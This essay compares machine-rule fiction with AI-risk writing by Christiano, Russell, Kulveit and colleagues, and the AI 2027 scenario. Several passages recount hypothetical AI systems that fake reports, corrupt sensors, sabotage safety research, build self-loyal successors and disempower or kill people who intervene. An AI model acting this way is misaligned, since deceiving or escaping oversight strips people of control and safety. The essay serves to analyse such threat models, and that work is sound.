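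The link to Asimov is therefore only a resemblance. Even if Christiano had read Asimov, he could have taken the idea of powerless leaders from large organisations, and the essay makes that origin more likely. It compares the early stages to corporate lobbying and to principal-agent problems in human institutions, and lists corrupt bureaucrats among the things that seek influence. Christiano also says that none of his concerns are new.

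### The story with more sensors

Christiano returned to the subject in 2021 with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's production web reminded him to post it. He said a broader community of people refining such stories had shaped it, so its documented sources are other scenarios.

"Outer" alignment means that people train an AI system towards the right goal, and "inner" alignment means that the system adopts the goal it was trained towards. Inner alignment is a surprisingly small problem in this story. The machines pursue what their training rewarded, which was making everything look good to the people checking. Christiano also made society more competent, the alignment problem harder and the outcome worse than he expected.

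The first failures are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones make sure that messages from a city will still sound reassuring, then let the enemy take it. People fix these problems by penalising systems for any fraud that comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and installing a hundred more cameras in case something tampers with the first.

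These measures succeed, and people get new homes and better health. When drones threaten to kidnap and extort, new regulations make somebody liable for every attack. The attacks stop, so people can see that the regulations work, but they cannot see how. Chief executives mostly decide what to delegate, and they sound well informed because AI assistants supply their talking points. Some AI systems warn of danger, but developers can always train such a system to produce frightening warnings, and eventually nobody can tell real warnings from bogus ones.

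By this point in the scenario, people have built an enormous system to ensure that trouble is never reported, and when it fails, the failure doesn't appear in the reports. The machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, fill the records with good news and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Humans end up "either dead or totally disempowered".

The executives with their talking points are closer to Asimov's officials than the generals in the 2019 scenario were. Nobody defies them, and they can keep giving interviews. But Asimov's Vice-Co-ordinators explain the world in their own words, and Byerley learns something from how several of them misunderstand it.

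One reader asked why all the AI systems seemed to be on the same side. Christiano replied that they fight constantly in ordinary ways, such as when the marketing systems of two hamburger chains compete for customers. But he said many of them would benefit if humans were deluded, so they would tend to bring that about, perhaps without any agreement. Unlike Asimov's Machines, which follow the same law, these systems share only an interest in good reports.

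Another reader asked why an inspection system would not earn a reward by exposing the seizure of the cameras. Christiano answered that the plan would have to consist of steps that humans could not recognise as bad even when someone pointed out every catch. He agreed that this was more pessimistic than his usual view, and thought it more likely that people would have time to use AI to solve the problem first. The whole transformation takes about three years in the story, but he guessed that it would really take between 3 and 30.

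### Is a slow loss an existential risk?

A LessWrong post from February 2024 argues in its title that *What Failure Looks Like* "is not an existential risk". Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers only extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of potential. At the end of Christiano's "whimper" scenario, people are alive and civilisation is spreading through the stars, with human values as "just one of many forces in the world". A citizen of a small country today also has little influence over the world's future, and nobody calls that an existential catastrophe.

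In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. That average includes the futures in which people succeed. If humanity were certain to fail, and in the worst possible way, he thought the loss would be close to 100 percent. But he was talking about alignment failure in general, and the whimper may be one of its milder forms. He also said that humanity cannot take many 20 percent losses. Five in a row would leave about a third of the original value.

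A second reply is that the loss of influence would be permanent. One LessWrong reviewer read the first half of the essay as the pessimistic counterpart of an optimistic post that Christiano wrote in 2013. In both, the whole economy takes off, and the outcome depends on how humane the system still is when it becomes competent enough to make its values permanent. A citizen of a small country can emigrate, or her country can join an alliance. In Christiano's scenario, people "ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory", and if that is right, they cannot correct the mistake later.

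So the disagreement is about whether later generations could regain control. If they could, the whimper would be a long period of bad government, but if they could not, it would meet Bostrom's definition even though nobody had died. Christiano asserts that the loss would last but argues for this only briefly. The objection is weaker against the second half of the essay, where the whimper can turn quickly into a total loss of control.

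### What Christiano kept

Compared with the nine assumptions of machine-rule fiction, the two stories look like this.

| Assumption | *What failure looks like* | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* |
|---|---|---|
| One machine governs | No, millions of systems do | No, but many gain from deluding humans |
| It has a plan | None in the first half; many rival aims in the second | None for humanity, beyond good reports |
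| Built-in rules bind it | No | No; training rewards only good results on paper |
| It is competent | At whatever people measure | Extremely |
| The handover was chosen and legal | Mostly | Yes, until the machines take the sensors |
| Officials stay in post | Yes | Yes, with talking points |
| People are comfortable | For a while | Until the end |
| Someone discovers the truth | Leaders may, too late | Experts see the danger but cannot prove it |
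| Technology stands still | No | No, it speeds up |

He keeps the assumptions that people hand over the work willingly and that officials stay in office while life gets better. The assumptions he drops are mostly about the machine. He does not need a ruling mind with a plan, because in his account ordinary training and competition are enough to move control away from people. He also cannot assume a First Law, because his subject is the difficulty of getting a machine to follow one.

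### Russell and "The Machine Stops"

Enfeeblement, the loss of skill and initiative that comes from handing tasks to machines, has a much clearer literary history. The show notes for the writer Sam Harris's podcast with Stuart Russell (Harris, 2016) list one story under discussion, "The Machine Stops". The notes are dated November 2016, before Russell's book came out, so he was not agreeing with a comparison that its readers had made.

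In *Human Compatible*, Russell warned that people could become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a line that *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) quotes. He compared the cruise to the one in the film *WALL-E*. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years each for a hundred billion people. He argues that they had to learn because society would otherwise have stopped working. Once machines can keep it running, that reason disappears, and he thinks the habit of learning could decay quickly.

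Russell's use of Forster's story is clearest in *If We Succeed* (2022). Most of the essay proposes that designers stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead make them uncertain about what people want, so that they ask questions, defer to humans and let people switch them off. Russell argues that even if all this succeeds, we would not be "home free", because humanity could still become a race of lotus eaters, "progressively enfeebled" as machines take over the management of civilisation. He says Forster imagined this future.

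A well-designed machine might refuse to help too much, to avoid this danger. In an interview after the book came out, Russell compared it to a parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces. But people find effort tiring, so they may choose machines that are a little more helpful and a little less protective of human vigour, then do the same with the next model. The end of that process comes from Forster, but the argument about why people would slide towards it is Russell's own.

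Russell also changed Forster's story, in which an underground civilisation dies because the Machine breaks down and nobody can mend it. Russell considers a human race without purpose or knowledge a disaster even if the machines never break down, and in the same interview he put it alongside nuclear war and climate change. His claim is harder to test than Forster's because it doesn't predict a collapse that could confirm it.

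Elsewhere in the essay, Russell also cites *Erewhon* and Frank Herbert's *Dune* for the idea of banning intelligent machines, and hopes for something "less drastic". He quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control, but ends the quotation just before Turing names *Erewhon*. He then says Turing was probably thinking of machines with badly chosen objectives.

In 2021 Russell gave the Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, announced in *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) that he would argue people would have "less and less control over AI" as it affected their lives more. According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he said the European Union had asked him whether Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics could become actual law. He called them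 illogical and unworkable, and proposed his own design principles. He had earlier argued that the Third Law, which tells a robot to protect itself, is unnecessary because a machine that serves people will stay in working order for their sake. Asimov's Susan Calvin had reasoned in much the same way about the Machines.

### The passengers and the captain

In *WALL-E* (2008), humanity has left a rubbish-covered Earth for a luxury spaceship. *The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (2022) describes passengers who, after about 700 years, rely completely on robots, spend their days in moving chairs with screens in front of them, and cannot get back into the chairs if they fall out.

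The comparison predates Russell's book. *Gnirut* (2018), an essay on living with autonomous machines, asked whether people with no work left would end up "fat and lazy, although potentially happy", like the humans in the film. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, later used the comparison in two surveys of AI risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), written with Mantas Mazeika, defined enfeeblement as a loss of know-how that leaves humanity dependent on machines and unable to govern itself, and likened this to the film. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), written with Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, made the same comparison at the end of an argument that competition leads companies to automate, people to lose the incentive to learn, and society to gradually become dependent on machines without any coup.

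The influence in these cases is stated but weak. The mechanism in both surveys is economic pressure, which plays little part in the film, and the argument would stand without the reference. The film serves as shorthand for the outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more casual, telling readers who have seen *WALL-E* that its humans somewhat represent the outcome. Forster matters more to Russell, who returned to the story over years and used it to describe a danger that his own technical proposal leaves unresolved.

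All of these writers used the film's passengers as an example, but not its captain. He is a clear example of a leader in name only. He makes the morning announcements while the autopilot, AUTO, steers the ship and follows a secret order never to return to Earth. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses the decisions of fictional machines to improve robot behaviour, records that AUTO deprives the humans of an informed choice and gives the captain an electric shock when he resists. The captain's example would have suited Christiano's argument about leaders better than Russell's about skills.

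The accounts of enfeeblement also leave out the ending of *WALL-E*, in which the captain struggles to his feet, switches AUTO off by hand and brings everyone back to Earth to plant crops. The film's humans quickly overcome seven centuries of dependence. If enfeeblement were so easily reversed, it would hardly belong in a survey of catastrophic risks.

### Do people lose skills when they use AI?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and David Krueger, listed enfeeblement as a type of risk. It noted that much of the research was observational, which made it hard to give clear policy advice. By 2026 researchers had also run experiments.

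The most alarming result from 2025 comes from an observational study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel, and looked only at examinations done without it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

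*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without one. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 percent worse than pupils who had never had one. A second chatbot, which gave hints instead of answers, improved practice even more and largely removed the harm. This gives some support to Russell's idea that a machine should sometimes decline to help, as a parent might decline to tie a child's shoelaces.

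Adults show a similar pattern. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half with an AI assistant. The assisted group averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Within the assisted group, participants who asked the assistant for explanations scored higher than those who had it write the code. The assistant did not make the work significantly faster.

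The doctors may have lost a skill they already had, while the pupils and programmers did not learn a new one. Russell's argument depends mainly on the second problem, because a civilisation loses the knowledge it does not pass on. The studies make the first steps of enfeeblement credible, but they lasted hours or months and covered single tasks, so they provide little evidence about the last steps. People have lost many skills to machines, such as long division, without harm as long as the machine was reliable and somebody still understood it. No experiment has tested whether a whole society would stop producing people who understand its machines, as happens in "The Machine Stops".

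*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* accepts Russell's call for a cultural response but argues that his emphasis on autonomy and ability misses the deeper loss of people's meaningful engagement with the world and each other. By that standard, people could keep their skills and still be enfeebled.

### When comfort does the damage

Enfeeblement depends more on comfort than on any of the other eight assumptions. In most machine-rule stories, people get comfort in exchange for control. For Russell, comfort also causes the loss of control, because people with an easy life stop practising their skills. People hand over control voluntarily, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the handover as countless small decisions to delegate, each sensible by itself.

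Russell's scenario also depends on the machines being competent, more than Forster's did, and he replaces Asimov's fixed laws with a machine that keeps learning what people want. His version has no single ruler, no secret plan and no officials who stay in post. Technology could also keep advancing in it, even if people stopped understanding how it works.

Some characters in the stories notice what has happened, such as Forster's Kuno, who trains his legs and climbs to the surface, and the captain in *WALL-E*. An enfeebled population might produce nobody like them. *ARCHES* therefore proposes that societies agree on measures of attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory and social skills, and track them along with physical health, so that somebody would notice a decline while people could still respond. Christiano's example of the police force suggests that the reliability of these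 figures would depend on who collected them.

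## 2025: the gradual disempowerment paper compared with the stories

Critch had described companies that no longer need people, and Christiano had described officials whose institutions no longer respond. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues combined these ideas in *Gradual Disempowerment* and explained why ordinary people have any influence. They think economies, cultures and states have treated people fairly well because they could not run without people. AI could end that dependence even if no machine rebelled.

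Most machine-rule stories are about who makes the decisions. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, cares more about whether the decision-makers still need everyone else. In August 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that a machine government would not scare him much as long as people were indispensable, and that he would be more scared of a human government that did not need them.

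### Why institutions serve people

The paper's argument has six steps.

1. People live within large systems, such as markets and governments, that mostly give them what they want, though nothing guarantees this.

2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.

3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.

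4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.

5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.

6. If they all drift in the same direction, people may no longer be able to command resources or change what happens. In the end they may be unable to feed themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. The influence people have without trying is hard to notice because nobody has ever lived without it. Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" and gave the example of North Korea, whose people have almost no say in how they are ruled, but whose government still has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

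The argument does not require disobedient machines. Duvenaud illustrated the fourth step with clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is bad, but producers who make something better lose their audience. If every producer had a perfectly loyal AI, the market would still reward clickbait, and the AI would be better at making it.

### Wages, purchases and land

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of income goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to show how much companies depend on ordinary people. The percentages overlap and cannot be added together, because one is a share of total spending and the other is a share of total income.

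Relative disempowerment can happen without workers becoming poorer. In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then multiplies output by ten, while the share that goes to wages falls to 6 percent. Workers still receive 60 units, but the other 940 now go to whoever owns the machines, and companies will design their products and lobby for laws with those owners in mind.

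An economist might object that people will always find some work, because trade is worthwhile even with someone who is worse at everything. Duvenaud accepts the theory but thinks the inconvenience of employing people could outweigh the gain. He pointed out that companies do not want to hire twelve-year-olds, even for a dollar an hour.

Another objection is that people will own the machines and collect the profits. Duvenaud answered by pointing to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who had land and political connections and could see the new industries growing, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not keep a small share of the income forever, which could be a very good living in an enormous economy.

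Such people become absolutely disempowered only if something they need becomes scarce. Duvenaud expects a long, comfortable period first, while the machine economy keeps doubling. He expects that economy eventually to run short of a basic resource, perhaps land or energy, so that a family living on its own acre begins to look wasteful. He compared this to property taxes that push old people out of large houses. Suppose a family pays a tenth of its income in land tax, and its income doubles every ten years while the tax doubles every five. After thirty years the tax takes four-fifths of the family's income, which still leaves the family more than it had left over at the start, but five years later the tax exceeds its income.

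Duvenaud's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that machines would bother to take the Earth from us, since it is a tiny part of the solar system and they would lose almost nothing by leaving it. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement. A city with a single government might decide to protect the forest next door for its monkeys. But if the city grows one house at a time, somebody at the edge of the forest will always want a bigger garden.

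### How culture fits in

Duvenaud said the chapter on culture was mostly Kulveit's idea. Ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a culture that ruined its members tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect he described as opposed to both violence and sex. If AI systems write, recommend and discuss most of what circulates, an idea can spread widely without being good for anybody.

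Duvenaud gave an example from a few weeks earlier. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but users who had grown attached to the old model protested so loudly that the company kept it. No one had planned this attachment, and it led OpenAI to keep devoting computing power to a particular AI. Duvenaud conceded that this was not disempowerment, since people had got what they asked for.

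Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written about AI-assisted coups, objected that people with money will still decide which culture gets made, even if machines make all of it. Duvenaud replied that films and books for humans would become a small niche beside a much larger exchange among machines, which would be able to destroy that niche. This reply concedes much of Davidson's point. People's tastes matter as long as they have money, so culture looks more like something that speeds up the other losses than a separate way to lose control.

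Kulveit and colleagues do rely on it for that purpose. People who are losing their jobs might ask the state to protect them, or try to make it shameful to replace workers. But companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and if they succeed, they will have more to spend the following year. People normally use one system to correct another, which becomes much harder if they are losing influence over all of them at once.

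### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to real rentier states, which often give their people little say. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it depends much less on taxing its citizens.

In an invented example, a government collects 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion of it from people's wages and purchases. A month-long general strike could cost it almost 7 percent of its annual revenue. After automation, it collects 400 billion, only 10 billion of it from people. The same strike now leaves the factories running and costs the government about 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

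Duvenaud's closest present-day comparison was Saudi Arabia, where relatives of the many princes hold undemanding posts that they may lose if they cause trouble. He also mentioned Norway, which was already a strong democracy when it found oil and has shared the wealth. Norway shows that oil money does not automatically make a government indifferent to its people, but it is only a partial test because the country still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army.

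He gave smaller examples from Canada. He thought public health officials there would have liked longer COVID lockdowns, but the government needed people back at work. In the summer of 2025, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods because of the fire risk but let industry carry on. These are his interpretations of the news, and governments had other reasons to end lockdowns, including pressure from voters. Still, the examples show how people can keep a freedom because they are useful, even if nobody defends it on principle.

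The argument also has some historical support from a case in which a state came to need its people more. Duvenaud cited the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why eighteenth-century Prussia began to educate ordinary people. In this account, armies with muskets needed soldiers with some schooling, so the elite gave its subjects more than it wanted to. If military need helped to create mass education, the end of that need might weaken the case for it.

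### "Franchise" with everyone voting

The chapter on states describes a country that still holds elections. Its elected politicians ask AI systems what to legislate, and humans "nominally" hold sovereignty. The most obvious comparison is Asimov's "Franchise", where elections also continue after voters have stopped deciding anything.

Voting matters less in both works, but for different reasons. Multivac replaces most voters by predicting how they would vote. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, everybody can still vote and officials may count the ballots honestly, but the government has less and less reason to act on the result. Multivac is still meant to work out what Americans want, and its questions about the price of eggs would make little sense if the government did not care whether people could afford them.

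Asimov's Norman Muller goes home proud, but Duvenaud also expects voters to become angry. He expects every politician to promise to protect jobs and every winner to find no workable way to slow automation, after which voters choose somebody who makes the same promise more firmly. He noted that no country held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons, so people are used to having no vote on matters that governments consider too important.

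### Byerley without the First Law

In Duvenaud's account, politicians become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He does not think this is bad at first, because good politicians already rely on advisers, and those who use AI well may represent their voters better. Asimov's Co-ordinator, Byerley, and his deputies are in much the same position. Ching, who runs the Eastern Region, calls his job a sinecure, the word Duvenaud uses for the posts of the Saudi princes' relatives.

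Asimov's people contribute very little to the decisions that shape their lives, but they are safe because the First Law obliges the Machines to look after them. Without that law, nothing in the story would explain why the Machines should keep a redundant population fed. Kulveit and colleagues start from this situation. In their paper, economies and states have no built-in duty to people, who are protected only because they are needed.

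*Gradual Disempowerment* also has no ruler like Asimov's Machines, so it attributes people's loss of power to other causes. One is that tax revenue no longer depends on people having jobs. Another is the automation of police and soldiers. A human army can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that expects a refusal will hesitate to give the order. Duvenaud added that if somebody announces on the radio today that he is the new president, people can call soldiers they know to find out whether it is true. With a robot army, only the few people with administrator access could tell them.

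In *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI systems can draft laws so complicated that citizens need another AI to tell them what they are allowed to do. Citizens lose their influence because the state can raise money, keep order and write laws without them. Nobody has to target them, whereas in "The Evitable Conflict" a Machine deliberately gives an engineer bad figures and he loses his post.

One passage in the interview is very close to Asimov's dialogue. When Byerley complains that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Susan Calvin replies that it never had any. Duvenaud likewise said that people's control over their governments is already weak, even in democracies. But Calvin takes this lack of control as a reason to accept the Machines, whereas Duvenaud thinks it has been tolerable only because every possible ruler needed us.

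### Seventy references and no fiction

None of the paper's 70 references is a work of fiction. The only remaining possibility is that a story influenced the paper indirectly, through a cited author who drew on it.

Alexander, Christiano and Bostrom, all cited in the paper, could plausibly have passed on a plot about machine rule, but none of them did. Alexander's essay on the ascended economy and Christiano's on slow failure don't name any stories. Bostrom was a likelier source, because he mentions *Brave New World* in his 2002 paper on existential risk and discusses Asimov's laws in *Superintelligence* as an example of how not to control an AI. But Kulveit and colleagues draw on his ideas about economies that leave people behind, which he based on evolution and economics.

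David Krueger, another of the six authors, wrote *ARCHES* with Andrew Critch in 2020, a year before Critch compared his automated factories to Philip K. Dick's "Autofac". That comparison is not evidence that "Autofac" affected a paper written four years later, though Krueger may well have heard of the story.

The paper's own images come from farming and history, including a comparison with Indigenous cultures. The most striking, which Jedlička picks out, likens people with little part in decisions to "cattle in an industrial farm". The cattle recall Butler's horses and dogs, but they are a slightly awkward choice. Farmers keep cattle for their usefulness, and the people in the paper are no longer useful, so horses after the arrival of the tractor would fit better.

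Butler and Hannes Alfvén came closer to this argument than Asimov did. In his 1863 letter, Butler expected machines to treat people well because they would need people to feed and repair them. This is the paper's central premise, though Butler presented it as reassuring. In Alfvén's *The Tale of the Big Computer* (1966), the narrator begins to wonder whether there is still any reason to keep humans once the computers can maintain themselves. Alfvén described the whole sequence of need, replacement and redundancy almost sixty years before Kulveit and colleagues. No document connects them to his book, so the similarity doesn't show influence.

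### What Duvenaud mentions instead

In an interview of more than two hours with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud named no machine-rule stories. His example of powerless leaders was the British monarchy, which once owned everything and gradually lost control as the real decisions moved to Parliament and the press. He feared that people would become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they did not understand. Byerley is in the same situation, but Duvenaud reached the idea through constitutional history.

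Some of Duvenaud's vocabulary did come from literature. He talked about "Molochian" competition, a term that AI researchers largely owe to a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander about Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Ginsberg's Moloch is a god of industry and war "whose mind is pure machinery". Duvenaud also compared the machine economy to a shoggoth with a human face, an internet joke about language models that borrows a monster from H. P. Lovecraft. Lovecraft's shoggoths were living tools that rose against their makers, so the image belongs, if anywhere, with stories of robot revolt. Duvenaud picked up both words as slang, and the argument doesn't rely on either.

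Other public statements also suggest this. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an interview, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*, whose summary covers property rights, forecasting and why AI alignment might become unpopular. For CBS News, Kulveit drew a comparison with oil states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* describes an article Duvenaud wrote for The Guardian about AI outcompeting people in work, creativity and friendship.

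Rudolf Laine has the clearest connection to fiction of anyone in this circle. In 2023 he wrote the short story "A Disneyland Without Children". Two years later he and Luke Drago published "The Intelligence Curse", an essay that treats the same problem as political economy and adapts its title from the "resource curse" of oil states. They then founded the company Workshop Labs, which Duvenaud advises.

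Popular versions of the paper mention fiction mainly to reject it. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary* places the reader in a rich and pleasant 2040 in which "Terminator has not taken over the world", and the reader then discovers that nobody has a job or any power. Utopian novels have long used a visitor who slowly learns how a perfect society works, and here the device turns the paper's abstract argument back into something like a story.

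### An earlier route to collapse

Others had described a slow catastrophe in academic terms before Kulveit and colleagues. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished "decisive" from "accumulative" AI risk in a paper that circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. The Future of Life Institute also published an essay in 2024 on how an AI takeover could happen gradually.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, AI systems manipulate people, weaken digital and biological security, spread surveillance, destabilise the economy and infringe rights. Society could survive any one of these harms, but together they leave it so fragile that a further shock brings it down. Kasirzadeh compares the public to a frog in slowly heating water.

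In Forster's "The Machine Stops," people get used to one fault after another until the whole system fails. The institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* may never fail. They could grow and win wars while doing less and less for the people who live under them. This would make the danger harder to see, because the usual signs of a failing state would be missing.

### Would it be so bad?

Some readers accepted the forecast but were not alarmed by it. When Kulveit and colleagues announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it.

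Duvenaud uses the same aristocrats as a warning, so the disagreement is about who benefits. Barnett's example is reassuring because the aristocrats' power passed to other people. If power passed to AI systems with lives worth living, an impartial observer might still approve. Duvenaud fears that competition would instead select for whatever grows fastest, whether or not it has a life we would recognise as good. He also sees no reason to leave this to chance, since people who kept control could still choose to create AI systems with lives worth living.

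He estimated a 70 to 80 percent chance of an outcome that destroys almost everything he values by 2100. He said the figure would be only 5 or 10 percent if he thought a future of flourishing competitors was good in itself, so most of his pessimism depends on a moral judgement rather than a prediction about technology. He also told listeners not to take his intuitions about the far future very seriously.

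Sympathetic readers worried instead about the lack of a solution. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence and strengthening democratic control, but says that nobody has a convincing plan. The blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* welcomed the paper and agreed, adding that all the known options seem horrible.

### Where are the protesters?

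Jedlička's critique, published in August 2026, is the most detailed attack on how smoothly these scenarios unfold. He objects more generally to their technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through.

Jedlička expects many of them to refuse. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers have gone on strike over AI, and protesters in San Francisco and London have gone on hunger strike. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or freedom to it. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, whereas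 Kulveit and colleagues foresee a "global and permanent" loss.

These precedents show that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds. Jedlička himself says that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won rules on AI because the studios needed them to write scripts. Strikes work when employers depend on workers, and AI would remove that dependence, so resistance will probably be strong early and weak later.

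Jedlička's most useful contribution is his idea of a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause by expecting advanced AI, possibly before it exists. If enough people act on that expectation while employers and governments still need them, they could change the course of the technology. Kulveit and colleagues do not rule this out, but they discuss it only briefly. Jedlička notes that they mostly assume an AI-enhanced security apparatus would prevent a revolution.

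Duvenaud had answered part of this a year earlier by describing a politically active society. People without jobs would have a lot of free time, and if they lived on a state income, they could increase it only by campaigning. He thinks governments would find this intolerable and restrict protest. In 2022 Canadian truckers opposed to a vaccine rule blocked the centre of Ottawa for weeks, but in an automated economy, he said, no protester will have a big truck. Wiblin was not convinced that governments would be under enough pressure to go that far while people still had money and votes.

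Duvenaud does not expect a smooth decline either. He thinks the most likely future begins with gradual disempowerment and ends with something faster, such as a coup by whoever controls an automated army. The paper was meant to show that people could lose control even without that last step. Jedlička's objection therefore counts more against the scenario as a forecast than against the claim that such a loss is possible.

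Whether countries could go their own way depends on how hard they compete. At a workshop that Duvenaud helped to organise in 2025, one speaker argued that rivalry between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant replied with a mathematical model in which only two rival powers settle into a stable balance and still spend generously on welfare, so the number of rivals might matter as much as the technology.

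### The rebels in the stories

Jedlička's criticism applies less to the fiction, because most of the stories include the opposition he finds missing from the paper. Vonnegut's workers riot, Forster mentions a Great Rebellion, and Asimov has the Society for Humanity. Jedlička cites Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines", a machine-rule text that does not appear in the paper, as an early account of a backlash.

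The novelists also had to explain why opposition fails. Williamson's humanoids operate on people who object. Asimov's Machines predict disobedience and move the disobedient to worse jobs. Jedlička allows in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee social unrest or even steer it. His objection applies more strongly to "Franchise", in which a whole country gives up voting and hardly anyone seems to mind.

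In *Erewhon* the rebels against machines win, so the novel is a good test of the claim that competition defeats those who resist. The Erewhonians can live without modern machines because mountains cut them off from everyone else. At the end of the book the narrator is back in England, looking for investors in a company that would ship them to Queensland to work on sugar plantations, and he points out that they have no gunpowder. Butler meant this as satire on missionaries and colonists, but Kulveit and colleagues would likewise warn a country that hoped to opt out of AI that it would be vulnerable to those that did not.

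### What remains of the nine assumptions

"Gradual Disempowerment" keeps the official who stays in post almost unchanged from the stories. It also keeps the legal handover, although people agree to it under pressure from competitors. The machines are highly competent, since otherwise nobody would prefer them to human workers. People are comfortable for a time, perhaps a long one, but only while the resources they need remain cheap.

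In the paper's scenario, many AI systems work for many companies and states, with no single machine in charge and no common plan. People can still lose power even if every system follows its makers' rules perfectly, as Asimov's Machines follow the First Law, because those rules govern what an AI does for its user, not what happens when millions of users compete. In "With Folded Hands", the humanoids' motto causes the disaster, and a better motto might have prevented it. Kulveit and colleagues do not think that better instructions for individual machines would be enough.

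Technology keeps advancing, and it has to, since growth is what eventually makes land and energy too expensive for people.

In Asimov's story, Susan Calvin has to discover what is happening, but in gradual disempowerment everyone may already know. Duvenaud compared the situation to the approach of a world war, which people can see coming and still fail to prevent. It is harder to tell how far disempowerment has gone. Some of his co-authors have been working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index, and he said that choosing what to measure is difficult. For example, a politician who makes better decisions with AI may be gaining power or giving it away. He compared people to a turkey that takes each day's feeding as more evidence of the farmer's good intentions.

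## 2025 to 2026: forecasts written as dated stories

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no year in which people lose control. A little over two months after it appeared, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario whose narrator says December 2027 was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

Other forecasters have since described the coming years as a series of dated events. Their scenarios include votes, leaks and named machines, which the gradual scenarios mostly lacked.

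### A vote of six to four

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, follows OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's staff hand over their own work first. In early 2026 an AI called Agent-1 speeds up their research by 50%, and a year later every researcher manages a team of AI agents. By June 2027 most of the staff have nothing useful to add. Some watch the performance figures climb, and others micromanage their AI teams and slow them down. When the better researchers suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago and it looked unpromising.

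In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4 and runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed. Training has rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and for seeming honest, so it likes success and treats its makers' rules as a nuisance. The safety team notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if the noise were disrupting deliberate sabotage. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and government officials join company executives on an Oversight Committee. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

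After the vote, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of people. Agent-5 wins trust through office politics and lobbying. AI 2027 avoids giving it hypnotic powers and says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Senior officials talk to it for hours every day. When China offers large concessions for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while winning, and he nods.

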